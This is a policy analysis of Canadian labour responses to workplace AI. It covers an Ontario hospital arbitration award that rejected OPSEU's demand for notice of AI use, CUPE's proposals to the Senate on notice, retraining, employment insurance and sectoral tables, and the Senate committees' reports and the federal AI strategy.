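The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) tried and failed to win hospital staff a right to notice of AI. On 17 August 2026, a three-member interest arbitration board chaired by Colin Johnston set the terms of the union's new agreement with hospitals represented by the Ontario Hospital Association. In interest arbitration, a neutral board decides the terms that a union and employer couldn't settle.

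The award covered 14,000 allied and paramedical employees in 65 bargaining units at 57 hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter. The board held hearings in March and executive sessions between May and July. The agreement runs from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2027, so more than two-thirds of its term had passed by the date of the award.

AI was one of about 20 non-wage issues that OPSEU brought to the board. The union wanted hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. The board refused to change the existing article on technological change because it considered the wording broad enough to cover AI-related changes.

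However, OPSEU asked for much more than the existing article provides. The agreement that the award renewed required hospitals to give advance notice, as far as practicable, only of changes they had already decided to introduce and that would significantly alter employees' status. Hospitals also had to discuss the effects and offer up to six months' training if employees needed new skills. Casual part-time staff had none of these rights.

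Suppose a hospital tests AI that drafts messages for a department's staff, and nobody's job changes. OPSEU's proposal would have required notice as soon as the hospital expected to use the software. The existing article probably wouldn't require any. If the hospital later decided to cut three jobs because of the software, the article would apply, but the union would have missed the chance to influence the purchase and the trial. The board was probably right that the existing wording can cover AI, but that wording doesn't give the union the early notice it wanted.

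Ontario law made OPSEU's task harder. It bars hospital and long-term-care workers from taking job action, as the Ontario Nurses' Association's *ONA serves province, advancing Charter fight for nurses’ bargaining rights* (2026) explains. Their unions therefore can't strike for an AI clause, and an arbitration board settles any terms the parties can't agree on.

Interest arbitrators try to reproduce the result that free bargaining would have produced. In a school board case described in Mondaq's *Precedent setting Ontario school boards release first interest arbitration awards*, an arbitrator named Goodfellow asked whether a party might have been willing to strike or lock workers out over an issue, and whether the side seeking a change would have had to give something in return. An arbitrator who reasons this way will tend to leave a workable clause alone. A new demand is particularly hard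 to win when it is made alongside about 20 others.

The approach is weak because nobody can know what hospital workers would have won in a strike that the law prohibits. The nurses' union is challenging the strike ban under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and announced on 1 September that it had served its application on the province. If the challenge succeeds, unions could put more pressure on hospitals over AI, though they might use that pressure to seek better wages or staffing instead.

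Under the award, hospitals can keep testing software without notifying OPSEU each time, as long as it doesn't significantly affect employees. They can also cite the award when another union asks for notice of every AI system.

But unions can also use the board's reason. If a hospital introduces AI that eliminates jobs and then claims that software isn't a technological change, OPSEU can cite the board's view that the article covers such changes. CUPE's hospital agreement has similar wording, so its locals could make the same argument, although the award doesn't bind them or their employers.

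OPSEU can try again when the agreement expires in March 2027. A documented case of a hospital introducing AI and cutting jobs without proper notice would probably strengthen its argument by showing that the existing article had failed.

### The case for mandatory notice and negotiation

In its brief to the Senate, CUPE asked governments to make employers inform and consult unions and workers before introducing any AI system or collecting data. It also wanted employers to provide information about AI and data every year, and to negotiate with unions over harm from technological change. In the fall, CUPE repeated its demand for notice, consultation and negotiation at the first meeting of the federal council on AI and labour.

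The Canada Labour Code already gives captioners at broadcasters part of what CUPE proposes, including 120 days' notice and a way to reopen bargaining. CUPE doesn't mention these provisions in the brief's passage on notice. Its proposal would go further by covering non-union workers and AI systems that affect only a few people, and by requiring yearly reports. To help most hospital and long-term-care workers, CUPE would also need to persuade the provinces. A provincial technological change law would help its Ontario members more than any federal amendment.

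Employers often object that AI is changing too quickly to make it practical to agree on contract language with unions. Chris Hudson, a vice-president at the British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT), made this argument to Phan Nay and added that the institute already had an AI council made up of different levels of its leadership. The faculty and staff union had asked for a joint committee, for AI to be added to the existing technological change language, and for people to review hiring and disciplinary decisions made by AI. It dropped these proposals to avoid delaying a settlement.

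The objection is reasonable if a clause names particular products or tries to predict what they will do. It is much weaker against a duty to give notice, which requires no forecast of the technology. The federal definition, from the early 1970s, can still cover much modern software because it describes a change in the workplace without naming a machine. Braunwarth similarly replies that unions already have a baseline in the film industry's contracts. An internal council is a poor substitute for consultation if workers' representatives have no seats on it.

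CUPE's demand covers "all AI systems", which creates a practical problem. A hospital with 60 software products, each updated four times a year, would have 240 updates to review. If half included some AI, the union would receive 120 notices, most of them about features such as spam filters and spelling tools. It could easily overlook an important notice about dictation software.

A better rule would require advance notice of any system that could affect jobs, pay, workload, discipline or monitoring, and a yearly list of all other systems. CUPE already proposes the yearly list. Employers would still have to decide which systems could affect workers, but a union could check the list for mistakes.

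A notice period would also delay the benefits of AI. If automatic captions saved the broadcaster in the earlier example $50,000 a week, a 120-day wait (about 17 weeks) would cost it up to $850,000. The actual cost would usually be lower, because the broadcaster could give notice while it installed and tested the system. Delay could be more serious for an AI scribe that gave doctors more time with patients, though a law could allow a short trial if the hospital cut no jobs during it.

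CUPE also doesn't say in its brief what should happen if negotiations fail. If employers needed the union's consent, a local could block a system that would benefit patients or viewers. If employers only had to hold meetings, they could go ahead without changing their plans. The Canada Labour Code takes a middle course by delaying some changes while the two sides bargain, then letting the employer proceed. Another option is binding arbitration over retraining, pay and severance, which would suit Ontario hospitals because their workers can't strike.

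The timing of consultation may matter as much as its length. Once a hospital has signed a five-year contract for dictation software and told doctors that transcription is ending, the union can do little more than negotiate the terms for staff who leave or move. If the hospital consulted transcriptionists before choosing a product, they could explain which reports the software would probably get wrong and suggest keeping some staff to check them.

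## CUPE's proposals for displaced workers and the official response

CUPE asked the Social Affairs Committee for four measures to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. It wanted employers to retrain them, organizations that receive public money for AI to stop cutting jobs, the government to strengthen Employment Insurance, and unions to help plan for change in each sector. In its interim report, the committee supports help for displaced workers in general terms but proposes no new duties for employers.

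### A duty to retrain

CUPE wants laws requiring employers to retrain workers who lose their jobs "due to AI". The brief doesn't specify how long the training should last, whether workers would draw wages during it, or whether the employer would have to offer them a job afterwards. It also doesn't explicitly require employers to pay for the training, although the duty would mean little if they could pass the full cost to someone else. The brief also asks the federal government to fund workplace AI training and programs for displaced workers, so CUPE may intend the cost to be shared.

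Suppose a hospital cuts a transcription job that pays $30 an hour, and the law requires it to pay the transcriptionist's wages through six months of full-time training. The wages would come to $29,250 over 26 weeks, and a $5,000 course would bring the total to $34,250. That is more than 140 times the $240 that the average Canadian employer spends on training per employee each year.

The hospital would pay $137,000 for all four workers and save $234,000 a year in wages, so it would recover the money in about seven months, not counting the price of the software. A profitable broadcaster could treat this as a cost of automating, but a hospital with a deficit might struggle because it would pay for the training before it received most of the savings.

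Deciding who qualifies would be harder. An employer could blame its budget for the job cuts, and workers would have to prove otherwise with documents that mostly belong to the employer.

CUPE could avoid this dispute by dropping the words "due to AI". Its central agreement with Ontario hospitals already ties retraining to a vacant job, whatever the reason for the layoff. A similar law would cost employers more, since it would also cover people who lost their jobs to budget cuts. But nobody would have to argue about whether AI caused a layoff, and the training would lead to a job.

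It would still miss some workers at outside firms. If a broadcaster buys captioning software and drops its captioning company, the company's respeakers may lose their jobs even though their employer never adopted AI. That employer has just lost a client and may have no vacancies and no money for training.

A fund paid for by the AI industry would handle this case better. The Make AI Work for Americans Act, a bill in the United States, would create one called the AI Horizon Fund. Supporters quoted in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) describe a tax on big technology companies that would help pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. A similar tax in Canada would fall largely on American companies, which could be a serious obstacle because Canada dropped its digital services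 tax in 2025 under pressure from the US government.

CUPE also wants employers to train people before their jobs are at risk. It cites a survey in which only 36% of workers said their employer had provided AI training, and it calls for this training to be mandatory whenever an employer introduces AI. The training would help a transcriptionist who moves to checking AI scribes' notes, but not one whose job disappears because doctors check the notes themselves.

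### No job cuts with public money

Under CUPE's second proposal, companies and organizations that receive public funding for AI "cannot cut jobs". Governments could write this into their funding agreements. Recipients would report their number of employees at the start and every year after, and repay some or all of the money if the number fell. Ottawa could probably attach the condition to money it gives a hospital, even though it can't regulate the hospital's labour relations.

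The recipient would bear most of the cost because it would keep paying people it would otherwise have laid off. Taxpayers might bear some of it if companies asked for larger grants in return.

Taken literally, the ban is too broad, because the brief doesn't include a time limit or any exceptions. Suppose a company with 200 employees receives a $1 million AI grant and then loses its largest customer. Keeping 20 employees it no longer needs, at $70,000 each, would cost $1.4 million a year, so the company would have done better to refuse the grant. A family practice might also turn down a free AI scribe, since accepting it would mean the practice could no longer leave a receptionist's job vacant.

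A narrower condition would be easier to defend. The recipient could promise not to eliminate jobs whose tasks the funded software performs for three years, and to repay part of the grant if it did. People could still argue about why a job was cut, but the grant application would at least describe what the software was for.

Even a well-written condition could apply to the wrong organizations. A start-up that receives public money to develop captioning software will probably hire programmers, so it could easily comply. The captioners work for the broadcasters that buy the software, and those broadcasters may have received no public money. To protect more workers, governments would have to attach the condition to subsidies for buying AI as well as for developing it.

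CUPE also suggested giving employers incentives to choose technology that helps workers do their jobs well instead of eliminating the jobs. For example, a government could favour funding a hospital that planned to keep transcriptionists to check AI scribes' notes over one that planned to end transcription. Incentives would probably meet less resistance than a ban, but the hospital could change its plans after receiving the money unless the funding agreement prevented it.

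### Stronger Employment Insurance

Employment Insurance (EI) is the federal program that supports people who lose their jobs. Its regular benefits normally replace 55% of a worker's insured earnings, up to a ceiling, for as long as 45 weeks. Part II of the program pays for training, wage subsidies and help with finding work, mostly through the provinces. Workers and employers fund EI through premiums, and employers generally pay 1.4 times as much as their employees.

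CUPE asked for more EI Part II funding and for unions to be involved in the training. It also wanted EI to give "security and support" to workers affected by technological change, but didn't propose a benefit rate or duration. A transcriptionist who earned $1,125 a week would receive about $619 at the usual 55% rate. Each increase of five percentage points would add about $56 a week.

One could cite Mehdi and Frenette's results to argue that AI hasn't caused enough unemployment to justify the expense. This is a good argument against a special benefit for people displaced by AI, but a weaker one against improving EI for everyone. Improved EI would help a captioner who lost a job to software without requiring proof that software was the cause.

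The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from exposed occupations have more trouble finding work, which also supports CUPE's proposal. If an unemployed person's monthly chance of finding a job fell from 20% to 15%, the share still looking after ten months, roughly when the longest benefits end, would rise from 11% to 20%. Longer benefits and better training would matter more to these people than a slightly larger weekly payment.

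But EI wouldn't cover everyone. Self-employed transcriptionists don't normally qualify for regular benefits, and employees whom NL Health Services planned to reassign wouldn't qualify while working in their new jobs. People who would have applied for positions lost to attrition may never have paid premiums. The better social assistance and child care that CUPE requested could help some of these people.

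Paying for EI through premiums would also become difficult if AI eliminated a large share of all jobs. Suppose that of 100 people in the labour force, 93 are working and seven are unemployed. If AI eliminated nine jobs, 84 would be working and 16 unemployed. If each unemployed person received the same benefit as before, premiums per worker would have to rise to about two and a half times their old level. Governments would probably need another source of money, such as a tax on companies that had profited from automation.

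### Sectoral planning tables

Fourth, CUPE proposes that the federal government re-establish sectoral partnership tables, where unions and employers would plan for changes in their industry's workforce. CUPE told senators that workers outside Quebec have few permanent bodies where they can share information and negotiate plans through their unions. The tables would deal with recruitment and retention as well as AI's effects on jobs, training, health and safety, and human rights.

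For example, eight hospitals in one region might each plan to cut four transcription jobs over the next two years. Four people are too few for a class, but the hospitals could retrain all 32 together. A table could find out which jobs the hospitals expected to fill and choose a course to match. It could also ask the hospitals to stagger the cuts so that the 32 workers weren't all looking for work at once.

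CUPE didn't include a budget for the tables. Presumably, the federal government would pay to run them, and unions and employers would contribute staff time. The tables should cost far less than higher EI benefits.

A table could hold meetings and achieve nothing. An employer could attend and still keep its plans to buy software secret. Existing employers and workers might also pay little attention to people trying to enter the occupation.

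CUPE's proposed laws on notice and yearly reporting would reduce the secrecy problem by giving the tables reliable information. Without those laws, the tables might work best in health care, because public hospitals have less reason than competing broadcasters to hide their plans from one another. The provinces would have to take part, since they are responsible for most hospitals.

### The Social Affairs Committee's interim report

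The Senate of Canada's interim report deals with job losses mainly in Recommendation 4, where the committee asks the federal government to work with the provinces, territories and "other partners" to prepare the labour market for disruption from AI. Besides measurement and research, the committee wants Ottawa to support "workforce transition and adaptation programming". The Senate's web page for the report mistakenly prints the text of Recommendation 3 under Recommendation 4, but the PDF has the correct wording.

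Such programs could include the training CUPE wants, but the committee did not specify who should pay for them or who should qualify. It did not recommend a duty to retrain, a ban on job cuts at publicly funded organizations or any change to EI. It also did not name unions among the partners, though its wording does not exclude them.

Recommendation 2 could leave some CUPE members worse off. It asks the government to support the use of AI in the public sector and to keep investing in computing capacity, but attaches no conditions about jobs. A public employer could therefore get help to automate a job before any program existed to help the person who did it.

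The committee's endnotes quote CUPE three times, on the need for a national literacy strategy, on bias in AI systems, and in support of Recommendation 4. The endnote for Recommendation 4 quotes general headings from CUPE about retraining, planning and public-sector capacity. The only other source it quotes is Glenda Crisp, head of the Vector Institute, an AI research organization in Toronto. Crisp was explaining why it is hard to become more productive through AI, and mentioned retraining staff as part of the answer.

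The endnotes don't mention CUPE's most newsworthy claim, about jobs already lost, so it had no visible influence on the recommendations. The senators didn't necessarily reject the claim, since the endnotes cite only some of the evidence.

The committee based its warning about mass unemployment largely on predictions. It quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI to cause massive unemployment, and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, who said that by default "we all become unemployable". The closest it came to evidence of current losses was a submission from Olivier Blais of Moov AI, who described "early signals" that junior roles were shrinking in occupations exposed to AI. CUPE's examples were more specific, though they included no numbers.

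The Senate of Canada gave the labour market more prominence in its news release than the committee had in the study. The release began with the need to prepare for disruption, and Senator Yonah Martin warned of "mass unemployment in certain sectors". The committee had left a detailed study of the labour market for a later phase.

CUPE had urged the committee to hear from unions in many sectors. The senators could still do so, because they were still accepting written submissions and requests to appear. But their final report was due by 31 December 2026, only about six months after the interim one, and they also planned to study data sovereignty, the threat of superintelligence and beneficial uses of AI in the later phases.

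In May 2024, a House of Commons committee recommended that two federal departments review whether federal labour legislation could protect workers' rights as employers adopted AI. The Social Affairs Committee's Recommendation 4 doesn't mention labour legislation. The Labour Program's 2026 consultation on the Canada Labour Code covers some of the same issues, but a consultation doesn't give workers any new rights.

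### The Human Rights Committee's finding

The Senate of Canada's Human Rights Committee studied AI between February and May 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, called AI's net impact on jobs "inconclusive". The committee found that AI could assist and displace workers, and might reduce entry-level opportunities for young people and deepen existing inequalities.

The Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights had heard conflicting evidence. One witness said on 13 April that AI had not yet reduced the number of junior roles. A week later, another witness said that entry-level jobs were vanishing and that many of the losses would be permanent. Both could be partly right if some employers had stopped hiring beginners while others had not, but nobody could yet test the prediction that many losses would be permanent.

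The committee's finding is about AI's net impact on jobs. If AI eliminated 5,000 clerical jobs and created 5,000 technical ones, the net impact would be zero, but the clerical workers would still need new work, and few could move straight into the technical jobs. The finding is therefore compatible with CUPE's claim about its own members. It is a reason to be cautious about designing programs for mass unemployment, but not to delay help for people who have already lost their jobs.

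The committee called for an approach based on human rights that would protect economic security, accountability and equal opportunity. It also expressed concern about workplace surveillance and discrimination by algorithms, two of the subjects Sarah Ryan had raised on CUPE's behalf.

### The AI for All strategy

The federal government announced AI for All, its renewed national AI strategy, on 4 June 2026. According to the Senate of Canada's interim report, the strategy commits to creating AI-related jobs and identifies priority sectors for AI. The Social Affairs Committee welcomed both but asked how the government would create the jobs and measure the results. It also asked for more information about teaching AI skills to people who are not students or youth. Such training would matter a great deal to transcriptionists with ten or more years in the job.

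Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported that the Conservatives and independent experts considered the 50-page strategy "very short on details". The lack of detail about jobs is a weakness, because a promise of new AI jobs is of little use to a transcriptionist in rural Newfoundland if the jobs are for programmers in Toronto. A better target would be the share of displaced workers who find new jobs within a year at close to their old pay.

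Labour and human rights advocates wanted enforceable accountability to back up the "AI for All" strategy's commitments to equity, particularly as employers use AI more in hiring and performance management, according to HR Reporter's *Human rights, labour advocates raise concerns about 'AI for All' strategy*. Business and research groups were more positive. In *Think twice*, a guide published by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, Mertins-Kirkwood and Pettigrew (2026) argue that the public's worries about AI, including those about jobs, have received too little attention.

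CUPE had expected the strategy to neglect workers. In a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, it complained that the government's October 2025 consultation was rushed and favoured corporate interests. The government had appointed a CUPE representative to its AI Strategy Taskforce, but the union objected that the taskforce excluded many other groups, including other unions.

Six days after the strategy, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would restrict social media for people under 16 and create new duties for chatbot services. The bill would not help displaced workers either, and the Social Affairs Committee noted that it would not regulate AI more generally.

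### The AI and Labour Advisory Council

The AI and Labour Advisory Council, which includes 12 unions, gave unions another way to put their case to the federal government. CUPE reported on the council's first meeting in October 2026. At the meeting, it repeated several demands from its brief, including better employment insurance.

The council partly addresses CUPE's complaint that the earlier taskforce left out other unions, but it can't replace sectoral tables. A national council can advise on EI or the Canada Labour Code, but it is poorly placed to work out how many transcriptionists in one province need retraining, or which hospitals have vacancies for them. It is also advisory, so employers don't have to follow its recommendations.

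The council could still be useful if it persuaded the government to try some of CUPE's proposals on a small scale. For example, Ottawa could pay for retraining in a few occupations and compare how quickly those workers and similar workers elsewhere found jobs. That would provide better evidence for a national program than the brief or the interim report.

### Proposals, recommendations and laws

The table compares CUPE's proposals with the Social Affairs Committee's recommendations and with known federal measures.

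| CUPE asked for | The committee recommended | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| A duty on employers to retrain workers displaced by AI | Support for transition programs, but no duty on employers | No such duty known; the government consulted on training in 2026 |
| No job cuts at organizations that receive public AI funding | No such condition | None known |
| Stronger EI and more Part II funding | No specific change to EI | No AI-specific change known |
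| Sectoral planning tables | Coordination with provinces, territories and other partners | No new tables known; the government created a national advisory council |
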